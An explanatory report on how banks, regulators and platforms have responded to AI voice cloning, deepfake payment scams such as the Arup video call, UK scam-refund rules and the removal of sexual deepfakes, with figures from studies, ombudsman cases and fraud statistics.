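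Voice cloning improved quickly before most banks had reason to worry about it. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) gives results from a recurring contest for software that makes one person sound like another. Listeners judged 70% of the best system's samples to be the person being imitated in 2016, 80% in 2018 and almost all in 2020. By 2023, new systems could copy a voice that was not in their training data using a few seconds to a few minutes of audio.

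Better voice-matching software may still accept cloned voices. *To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (2024) tested eight voice-matching systems on 29 kinds of fake speech that they were not designed to catch. Speech from neural networks, the technology behind current cloning tools, was consistently harder to reject than speech from older methods. All the fakes came from collections published in 2015 and 2019, so today's clones are probably even harder to reject.

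### Liveness checks and synthetic-speech detection

A bank can try to check whether a live person is speaking as well as whose voice it is. In the simplest liveness check, the caller repeats a random phrase, which defeats a recording prepared in advance. But a text-to-speech tool can produce any phrase the criminal types, and newer software converts the criminal's own speech into the customer's voice during the call. A September 2025 study by the security company NCC Group found that people with limited skills and money could set up such live conversion, according to a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

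A synthetic-speech detector instead looks for traces that cloning software leaves in the sound. The bank then has two scores to combine, since it should accept a caller only if the speech is real *and* belongs to the customer:

P(real and customer) = P(real) × P(customer, if real)

If the voice match gives a probability of 0.99 but the detector gives only a 0.2 probability that the speech is real, the combined probability is about 0.2 and the bank should reject the call. The detector will also reject some genuine callers. If the voice match wrongly rejects 5% of customers, the detector wrongly rejects 2%, and the errors are independent, the bank rejects 6.9% of genuine customers (1 − 0.95 × 0.98).

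Early results were encouraging. In a 2022 contest, the best combined system had an equal error rate of 0.13%, lower than that of a leading voice-matching system tested without fakes. In *SASV 2022* (2022), the organisers hoped this result would ease worries about fake voices. However, the contest's fakes came from a 2019 collection, according to *Tackling Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification with Multi-Model Fusion* (2022).

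The next major test, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), was harder. It used speech from far more speakers in more varied recording conditions. Contributors first tried out their fakes on stand-in detectors, and some attacks were designed to mislead the detector. These attacks severely weakened the organisers' baseline systems, although the contestants' systems did substantially better. A bank needs to know how well its detector performs against cloning software released after the detector was trained, and a 2024 contest is weak evidence about voices made in late 2026.

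Some financial firms are still confident in voice checks. The American broker Schwab tells customers that deepfakes are "no match for sophisticated technology" such as its own voice check. Schwab is describing its own product, and independent tests with current cloned voices would be much more useful.

### How well people recognise clones

Bank staff are unlikely to detect cloned voices reliably by ear. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial product from ElevenLabs. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person's voice, listeners said "same" about 80% of the time. Listeners rarely mistook two real people for the same person, even though the researchers had paired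 strangers with similar voices.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If bank staff were equally accurate and rejected every voice that sounded artificial, they would turn away about a third of genuine customers. If 1 caller in 1,000 used a clone, only about 1 in 540 rejected callers would be using one.

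The clips in the study averaged only about five seconds, and listeners were more accurate with longer ones. But the listeners knew that some voices were fake, which a busy call-centre worker has no reason to suspect. A relative of the speaker might do better than either group, because the study's listeners didn't know the speakers.

### Consent checks in voice-cloning products

Companies that sell cloning tools could make impersonation harder by checking that the speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports in March 2025, found that four of six products lacked basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami gives details for each product.

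| Product | Consent check in early 2025 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user ticks a box claiming permission | Nobody checks the claim |
| Resemble AI | The user records the voice live | Consumer Reports played a recording into the microphone |
| Descript | The speaker reads a specific consent statement | A user could clone the statement with another product |

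Only Descript's check was much of an obstacle. A criminal could avoid it by choosing another of the six products, four of which were free, or by using an open-source tool.

At least one company, Speechify, has since changed its process. By July 2026 it showed users a script to read before it cloned a voice, but it didn't check that they had read it, and they could upload a file instead, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The complaint is an advocacy document asking regulators to act against Speechify, although its claims about the script come from its writers' own tests. In April 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo and other voice companies to ask how they verify consent and how many users they have banned for scams.

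### Three journalists' tests and the warnings that followed

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, broke into his own Lloyds account with a cloned voice. He made the clone for free by uploading about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs. The bank's voice check rejected the clone several times but accepted it after he adjusted it to sound more natural. Cox also had to give his date of birth, which criminals can often find online. He could then see his balance and recent transactions.

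Lloyds replied that it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices and knew of no case of one being used to defraud its customers. It also said voice login had significantly reduced phone-banking fraud. Cox himself thought most customers were probably still safer with voice login, because attacks with cloned voices were so rare.

A Wall Street Journal reporter also got past a bank's voice check. That May, the chair of the US Senate Banking Committee asked six large financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, what they were doing about the problem, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. Some banks were still introducing voice login. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024 that it would do so as part of a €34 million upgrade to its phone and customer systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics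 to authentication for phone interactions*.

In November 2024 the BBC presenter Shari Vahl repeated the experiment at Santander and Halifax, using a clone made from a radio interview. Both banks accepted the clone, even when she played it through an ordinary iPad at home. Halifax is in the same banking group as Lloyds, so any countermeasures the group had added in the 21 months since Cox's test did not stop a simple clone.

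In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl points out that she called from her registered phone, which a criminal would first have to steal. Both banks said that voice login was safer than security questions, which is reasonable if the alternative is asking for a date of birth. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice login, but a bank may not recognise a successful clone and may mistake the loss for another kind of fraud. Vahl had interviewed a woman who trusted a caller claiming to be from her bank because he knew about her recent transactions. Cox got access to the same kind of information with his cloned voice.

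The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) issued an alert about deepfakes two weeks before the BBC's report. The alert mostly concerned criminals who open accounts with forged identity documents and had little to do with voice login. FinCEN recommended multifactor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof, and live audio or video checks. It acknowledged that criminals could generate answers to a live check but thought inconsistencies might expose them.

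In July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told bankers at the Federal Reserve that accepting a voiceprint to move a lot of money was "a crazy thing to still be doing", according to Fortune (2025). Altman had no special knowledge of bank fraud, but Cox and Vahl had already shown that the weakness was real.

### Which firms kept voice login

Some of the biggest suppliers of voice recognition abandoned it before their customers did. Amazon announced in May 2025 that it would end its voice-recognition service for call centres, and Google removed its own from its website two months later (Mitchell, 2025, *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*). Microsoft retreated only partly. In *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), it announced a new voice login feature for September 2026.

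The banks and brokers below kept voice login, at least until the dates shown, though several combine it with something else.

| Firm | Latest evidence of voice login | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyds | November 2026 | Account details; security questions if the voice fails |
| Halifax | November 2025 | Other methods for customers who aren't eligible |
| first direct | Early 2026 | Questions from staff if the voice fails |
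| NatWest | May 2026 | A passcode sent to a mobile phone at enrolment |
| Schwab | 2026 | Synthetic-voice detection |
| Fidelity | 2026 | Not stated |
| Vanguard | 2026 | Compulsory security codes by text or phone call |

The Halifax entry comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*, in which the bank refused to enrol a customer and wouldn't explain why. Identity Week reports that in May 2026 NatWest stopped relying on customers' consent as its legal basis for using biometric data. Fidelity tells customers that nobody can duplicate their voiceprint, which may be true of the stored file, but a criminal with a cloned voice doesn't need the file. Vanguard's combination of a code and a voice check is the most useful in the table, provided callers have to supply both. Wells Fargo told KQED that its customers must combine voice verification with another method.

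In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733*, a customer of the bank first direct argued that its voice login system struggled with regional accents. The ombudsman found no evidence of this and blamed poor reception. The ombudsman also called the bank's reliance on voice login reasonable, partly because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN", although Cox had imitated a voice almost three years earlier.

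### Replacements and whom they exclude

The strongest replacement for voice checks is a device-bound key. When a customer registers a phone, the phone creates a secret key that stays in its secure chip and gives the bank a matching public key. When someone calls the bank, the bank sends the registered phone a random number. The owner unlocks the phone, which signs the number with the secret key, and the bank verifies the signature with the public key. A criminal with a perfect copy of the customer's voice still fails this check because they don't have the phone.

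Customers usually see this check as an in-app message asking whether they are on the phone to the bank. A thief with the customer's unlocked phone may be able to answer it. After robbers used victims' phones to empty their accounts, JPMorgan Chase added an optional extra login step to its app. Many customers will evidently accept a little more effort. According to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*, three-quarters of new users of fingerprint or face login turned the step on, as did more than half of existing users.

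In a call-back, the bank hangs up and dials the number it has on file. This works with a landline and defeats a caller who is only faking the customer's number. It fails if the criminal has persuaded the phone company to transfer that number to another SIM card. It can also fail for honest customers. When the Santander customer with the crackling line wanted to make another transfer in July 2025, the bank tried to call her back, but she had switched off her phone.

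None of these methods protects a customer or employee who has been deceived into sending the money personally.

People without a smartphone have the most to lose if banks remove voice login. Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5690207* describes a NatWest customer who tried to move just over £20,000 to a new savings account by phone in March 2025. The bank required a passcode sent to a mobile, which he didn't have, and he couldn't get to a branch. A month later an adviser made an exception for a £500 transfer and called his landline to enrol him in voice recognition, the only method that worked for him.

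Older customers are especially likely to be in this position. A 68-year-old woman told the consumer organisation Which? that she was scared of internet banking and feared her bank would force her to use it. In New Zealand, a man complained that compulsory confirmation through an app discriminated against older customers such as his wife. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected the complaint in *Bank’s authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025) because the rule applied to everyone, though such a rule can still be much harder for some people to follow.

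Going back to security questions isn't a good solution, because genuine customers can fail them and criminals may know the answers from stolen data. *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (Banking Ombudsman Scheme, 2026) describes an older customer in New Zealand who failed her bank's questions in August 2025 and lost her online access. Banks could give people without smartphones a small device that generates codes, or offer to call them back at an agreed time. They could also limit what a caller can do with a voice match alone.

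### The adaptation dates

Criminals were using cloned voices before the tools became widely available. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers after criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a client, according to the Joint Economic Committee. That fraud deceived a person rather than an automated voice check, and large losses through voice login remain undocumented.

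The first effective response is also hard to date. Lloyds mentioned countermeasures in 2023 without describing them, and the BBC's test the following year suggests that they were inadequate. FinCEN's recommendations are not binding. Jakimenko (2026) argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the EU's AI Act also lacks needed rules on identity verification.

| Adaptation date | Cloned voices and banks' identity checks |
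|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | By February 2023, when a free product with weak checks could get past a bank's voice login |
| First large documented harm | 2020, with $35 million in transfers from a bank in Hong Kong; not established for automated voice login |
| First institution-wide response | Not established; Lloyds mentioned unspecified countermeasures in February 2023 |
| Binding duty or standard in force | None specific to cloned voices identified by December 2026 |

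## Delaying, blocking and refunding scam payments

In an authorised payment scam, a criminal tricks a customer into sending money, for instance by calling with a clone of a relative's voice. The customer passes every identity check because they are the real account holder, so the bank has to assess the payment itself to stop the scam.

### The Arup transfers

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, which the criminals had made from public video and audio, according to the Hong Kong police. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15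 transfers to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week after the first message by checking with head office.

Nobody had broken into Arup's systems. Little is public about Arup's payment rules or the banks' checks, so the table shows where a rule could have worked, whether or not one existed.

| Point in the fraud | Rule that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| A message asks for a secret payment | Company: phone the person back on a number from the staff directory |
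| Colleagues repeat the request on video | Company: never treat a call as approval, whoever appears on it |
| The employee enters five new recipients | Company: have a second person approve them. Bank: check the account names |
| The first transfer leaves | Company: require a second approver. Bank: hold large first payments to new recipients |
| Fourteen more transfers follow | Bank: assess the payments together and limit the daily total |
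| The money arrives | Receiving banks: freeze sums that don't fit the account's history |
| Head office denies the request | Banks: recall whatever is left |

Phoning the finance chief is the easiest of these rules to follow, and it works however good the deepfake is, because the real finance chief answers. A second approver helps only if that person checks independently, since the criminals could have invited both employees to the same deepfake call. The fraud was harder for the banks to detect because the transfers averaged about HK$13 million, which may not be unusual for a large engineering firm.

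### Controls before the money leaves

A payee-name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. The largest UK banking groups introduced it from 2020, covering around 90% of transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. (APP stands for "authorised push payment", the British term for these scams.)

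The check is most useful when the victim means to pay a real business but a criminal has supplied a different account number. UK losses to invoice scams, which work this way, fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The timing is consistent with the check helping, but the banks that UK Finance represents also improved other controls in those years. The check does little against a fake investment company whose account is in the company's name. A caller with a cloned voice can also explain away a mismatch, for example by claiming the money has to go through a lawyer.

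Next, software scores the payment for risk. The score rises if the recipient is new, the amount is unusually large or several payments are made in quick succession. Scams are hard to pick out because they are a tiny share of what customers send. In the year after October 2024, about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, went to scammers. If a bank's software flagged 80% of scam money and 1% of legitimate money, then for every £1 million sent it would flag £93 on its way to scammers and about £10,000 of legitimate payments. Less than 1% of the flagged money would be part of a scam, so the bank could reasonably question those payments but couldn't refuse them all.

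One firm told Frontier Economics that after it added machine-learning models, payment holds, clearer name-check messages and other controls, its scam losses were around half what the firm itself had forecast. The firm made these changes together, so the effect of the machine-learning models alone is unknown.

If the score is high, the bank may show a warning, such as a question about whether someone has told the customer to move money to a "safe account". UK Finance acknowledges that customers who believe in the recipient are likely to pay anyway. Scammers can also tell victims which warnings to expect and how to answer the bank's questions. Banks told Frontier Economics that in high-risk cases, specialist staff often have to talk to the customer directly to "break the spell". The evaluation does not separately estimate how many scams the warnings prevent.

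A payment hold gives the customer time to reconsider or phone a relative. Since 30 October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for up to 30 days at a time if that person refuses to believe that they are being scammed.

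The clearest figures on stopping a payment in progress come from bank branches. Under the UK's Banking Protocol, staff who suspect a scam call the police while the customer is still there. They made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, and UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. Police arrested both roofers. Customers who pay through an app don't deal with a cashier who could spot a scam.

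Holds also delay legitimate payments, which can matter a great deal to someone buying a house. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls added some friction, mostly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, but found little evidence of wider harm to customers or businesses.

### Controls after the money leaves

Stolen money usually arrives in a mule account, which someone opened, lent or sold for criminals to use. The receiving bank can look for signs such as several large transfers suddenly entering a student's account and leaving within minutes. In the UK, receiving banks rarely had to refund victims before October 2024, so they had less reason to look for these signs. A new rule then made them pay half of each refund.

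The evidence of an effect is strongest here. Frontier Economics compared firms by how much scam money they received relative to all their incoming payments. The five firms with the highest rates before the rule cut them by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not improve at all. Firms with unusually bad figures would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but many told the evaluators that the new liability had led them to invest in better controls.

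Once a victim reports the scam, the sending bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return the money. The request often comes too late, because criminals quickly move money through a chain of mule accounts. Since the rule began, UK sending firms have recovered 16% of the money in refundable claims, and have recovered nothing in 72% of those claims. Arup's employee didn't contact head office for a week, which gave the criminals plenty of time to move the money.

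### The UK's refund rule

The last control is a refund, which moves the loss from the victim to the banks but leaves the criminal with the money. UK banks had a voluntary refund code from 2019, and in 2023 its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to scams. Most other firms refunded far less.

Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and small charities that lose money in domestic scams. The firm that sent the payment normally has to refund the customer within five business days, and the firm that received it bears half the cost. The sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. More than 99% of refundable claims are below that cap.

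The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Even if the Arup employee had worked in London, the rule would not have helped, because the company is far too large to qualify.

Between October 2024 and March 2026, firms refunded 88% of the money in eligible claims and closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics estimates that, when ineligible claims are included, the share of losses refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% after it. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they record claims differently.

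It is harder to tell whether the rule also reduced the number of scams. Frontier Economics estimates that losses over Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. But UK Finance reports that losses to authorised payment scams rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

Most of the contradiction comes from how the two sources date scams. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably date from before the rule. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so its estimate is weak on investment scams, the type that costs victims the most.

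UK losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives. People usually notice these fairly soon, so reporting delays explain less of the newest increase. Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, so some of the early improvement may have reversed since then.

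Some scammers also seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from personal accounts to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already increasing before the rule.

Frontier Economics estimates firms' extra costs at £44–56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, and scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, the result would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits exceed the costs, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much they would have grown.

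### Do refunds make customers careless?

A common objection to refunds is that customers will take fewer precautions if the bank covers their losses, and that some will invent scams to claim money. The £100 excess is meant to discourage this, and firms can refuse to refund customers who have been grossly careless. Neither rule applies to customers whose vulnerability made it much harder for them to protect themselves.

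There is little sign so far that customers are being careless or making false claims. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. They rejected only 0.2% as false. These figures may be too low, because firms told Frontier Economics that the exception for careless customers was hard to use, and a few said they suspected false claims that they couldn't prove. The rejection rate for lack of care also varies by firm, from zero at some to more than a quarter at one.

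A better reason to doubt the objection is that few people know about the rule. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of it, and only half of scam victims had tried to get their money back. People can't become careless because of a protection they don't know exists, though this could change as awareness grows. Even refunded victims have reason to be careful, since 85% of scam victims report long-term effects such as distress or loss of trust. The rise in purchase scams in 2026 could mean that shoppers have become less cautious or, equally, that criminals are placing more fake adverts.

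### Who pays in other countries

Suppose a parent gets a call in their child's cloned voice and transfers the equivalent of £5,000 for an urgent legal bill. The parent would normally get a refund in the UK, but would probably bear the loss in most of the other systems below.

| Place | Who pays when the customer made the payment | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving firms, half each, up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 |
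| Singapore | The customer; the framework covers only certain phishing scams | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Usually the customer, unless a company broke its duties | Act passed in February 2025; government still consulting on detailed rules that November |
| European Union | The bank, if the scammer posed as the bank; otherwise usually the customer | Provisional agreement in November 2025; transition period runs beyond 2026 |
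| United States | Usually the customer | No general federal duty to refund |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing in which a victim enters their details on a fake website and a criminal then makes the payment. If the bank neglected one of its duties, such as sending an alert when money leaves the account, the bank bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block fake text messages, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer pays. The framework gives companies clear tasks, but it doesn't cover the parent in the example, who made the transfer personally.

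Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers banks, phone companies and digital platforms, and allows fines of around A$50 million or more. It doesn't require automatic refunds, but a victim can get compensation from a company that failed to take reasonable steps against the scam. The parent's case would therefore depend on what each company had done. The detailed duties apply only once the government has designated an industry and written its code.

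The EU's planned rules would make banks refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police. The parent would not qualify, because the caller posed as a child. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer payee-name checks. According to EU figures cited by The Payments Association (2026), fraudulent bank transfers of all kinds, including those that criminals made themselves, caused €2.2 billion in losses.

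In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally protects consumers when someone else takes money from their account without permission. This protection does not apply when a scammer persuades the customer to make the payment, because the payment then counts as authorised. Since 2023 the payment network Zelle has required its member banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams, but this is a private rule with narrow conditions.

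The gap affects a lot of money, since Americans reported losing more in total through bank payments in 2025 than through any other method, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to address the role of online platforms. An update could reduce scams but would not by itself make banks refund victims.

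### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI has the most direct figures, because its report for 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the agency received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, out of $20.877 billion for all internet crime. The AI losses were 4.3% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of them, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which leaves $261 million for all other AI-related fraud.

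Even that smaller figure, the FBI's AI total, covers more than voice cloning. It also includes fake profiles, identity documents and videos, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI thinks the total may be too low, and victims who never realised a voice was fake have no reason to mention AI. Some victims may blame AI for a scam that didn't use it.

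The FTC's figures are even less informative about AI. It received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Impostor scams accounted for $3.5 billion of those losses, but a scam falls into this category whether or not the scammer used a cloned voice. Some of the costliest impostor scams began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuaded people to move their money to "protect" it, according to the FTC. The FTC also collects reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

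UK Finance sorts scams into eight types, none of them specific to AI. It blames AI for making it easier to start scamming and to imitate victims' friends and relatives, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Yet the types where a cloned voice seems most useful have become less costly.

| UK scam type | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a chief executive or other senior manager | £11.9 million | £5.6 million |
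| Posing as the police or a bank | About £68 million | £55.5 million |
| Investment scams | £158.1 million | £221.5 million |

These figures are evidence against a large wave of successful cloned-voice calls in the UK by the end of 2025. AI could still play a big role in investment scams, where criminals can use deepfakes of celebrities in adverts. A single successful scam can also greatly increase total losses. Arup lost more than three times what all UK victims of boss impersonation reported losing in 2025.

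To measure the effect of AI, banks would have to note how the scammer contacted the victim and whether there was a recording or other evidence of a fake. Most phone scams are not recorded, so many cases would remain uncertain even if banks kept careful notes.

### The adaptation dates

Authorised payment scams were a large problem before convincing voice clones became cheap, and the UK did not design its refund rule specifically for AI. The rule applies to domestic scams whether or not the caller used a cloned voice. It took effect about 20 months after a journalist showed that a free cloning tool could fool a bank.

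| Adaptation date | Authorised payment scams in general | Scams with cloned voices or deepfake calls |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | Not applicable; an ordinary phone call is enough | By February 2023 for cloned voices; not established for video calls |
| First large documented harm | By 2020, when UK victims lost £420.7 million | 2020, with the $35 million Hong Kong bank fraud; 2024 for the Arup video call |
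| First institution-wide response | 2019 for the UK's voluntary refund code; 2020 for payee-name checks at its largest banks | No separate response established; the general controls apply |
| Binding duty or standard in force | October 2024 for compulsory UK refunds | October 2024, under the same UK rule |

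## Removing sexual deepfakes from platforms

Platforms can't make people forget a sexual deepfake they have seen, so they can only remove it before many people find it and stop others from posting it again. Platforms long did this under their own rules, if at all. UK and US law has required it since 2025.

### One image from upload to removal

Suppose a teenager uses an AI tool to undress a classmate in a holiday photo and posts the result on a social network. The victim first has to learn that the picture exists. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people find out by searching for their own name, and others hear from friends or strangers.

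She then has to find the right form. According to the news site Indicator, a Cornell Tech student found that adverts for paid removal services can push these forms down the search results. *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a white paper from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, calls the reporting systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

Under US law, a valid removal request has four parts, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The victim, or someone she authorises, must sign it, say where the image is, state in good faith that she did not consent to it, and give contact details. The platform checks for all four. If the request doesn't say where the image is, the 48-hour deadline for removing it doesn't start.

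A moderator or software then decides whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows an identifiable person, and whether that person consented. The first two can usually be judged from the picture, but consent cannot. Sexual images of children are always illegal, so those decisions are simpler. With adults, a platform that allows pornography has to tell abusive pictures from consensual ones that may look the same, and it often has little evidence except the victim's word.

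If the platform accepts the request, it deletes the post and looks for copies. Under US guidance, it should also number each request, let the victim track its progress, and explain any refusal, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. If the picture appears on another site, the victim has to file a new request there.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines a year of removals of illegal content on five large platforms in the EU. Some of the content stayed up for weeks or months. In simulations, removing content within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw it, but removing it as slowly as the platforms did had no such effect. Attention to a post typically peaks within about 30 hours, so even a platform that meets a 48-hour deadline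 may act after most of the audience has seen the post.

### Hash matching and StopNCII

Platforms use hash matching to look for copies of known abusive pictures. Software turns a picture into a string of digits, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of the known pictures. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture does, so it can also find resized or lightly edited copies.

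A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. The distance between two hashes is the number of positions where they differ. The platform treats two pictures as a match if the distance is below some limit. Here is an invented example with eight squares and a limit of 2, though real hashes are much longer:

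| Picture | Hash | Distance from the stored hash | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deepfake the victim reported | 10110010 | 0 | Yes |
| The same deepfake, slightly cropped | 10110110 | 1 | Yes |
| A new deepfake made from the same holiday photo | 01011001 | 6 | No |

The last row describes the main weakness of hash matching against AI-generated images. A database can only hold hashes of pictures that someone has already submitted, but an image generator can produce a new picture of the same person in seconds, with a different pose and background. The new picture passes the check until someone reports it too. Li and colleagues point out that people can also edit an old picture enough to get it past the filter.

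The best-known database for adults is StopNCII ("NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate imagery), which the UK organisation SWGfL runs. A person picks an image on their own phone or computer, which calculates the hash and sends only that. Participating platforms can then block the image before anyone posts it. This suits someone whose former partner is threatening to share a real photo, because they often have a copy, but the victim of a deepfake usually has nothing to submit until the picture is circulating.

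Nobody at the database sees the pictures, which protects privacy but means nobody can check that they are intimate. A wrong hash could therefore block an innocent image. Perceptual matching also produces false positives. Suppose a platform checks 10 million uploads a day, and 100 of them are copies of pictures in the database. If the software catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 innocent pictures, it also flags about 100 innocent ones. About half the matches are then wrong, so the platform needs people to review them.

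### The audit of X

Li and colleagues tested how much a platform's response depends on the kind of report it receives. They generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used face recognition and reverse image searches to make sure that none resembled a real person. In 2024 they posted each picture ten times on X (formerly Twitter) from ten new accounts. They reported half of the 50 posts as copyright infringements and half under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. The reports were nearly the same, but the copyright reports said "I own the copyright to this photo" and had some extra legal wording, while the others said "This is a photo of me".

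| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures reported | 25 | 25 |
| Pictures removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | Not removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

For each woman, X removed all the copies of her picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were probably closer to five separate decisions. Even so, if the type of report made no difference, a five-to-zero split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

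US copyright law requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice, but when the researchers ran the test, no federal law required them to remove intimate images. Qiwei Li, who led the study, concludes in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

The legal duty is the most plausible explanation, but the two types of report differed in other ways. The copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration, which may have made the report more credible. In an early trial, a short copyright message didn't get a picture removed, and X asked for more information. The nudity form asked for official identification, which could have counted against reports from fictional women. A copyright claim is also easier to process because the moderator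 doesn't have to judge consent. The audit covered only one platform in one year, with pictures that averaged about eight views each. The best test would be to repeat it now that a nudity report also has legal force in the US.

Copyright is a poor substitute for such a law. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a victim often has no claim to a picture someone else took or made. X also passes the complaint, including the victim's name, email address and street address, to the person who posted the image. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that copyright law was designed to protect copyright holders, not the people in the pictures.

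The researchers also found that reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even when the same account had posted both.

### The US Take It Down Act

In October 2023, classmates of two American high school students used AI tools to make fake nudes of them from their social media photos. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), by the law professor Jess Miers, describes how the case led to a congressional hearing and then to the act. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, immediately making it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. The law's requirements for platforms took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026.

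The Take It Down Act now requires platforms to offer a clear way to request removal of a sexual deepfake and to delete it within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The law covers most public websites and apps where users post content, including social networks, messaging apps and games. It exempts internet providers, email services and sites where user posts are incidental, such as a news site with a comment section.

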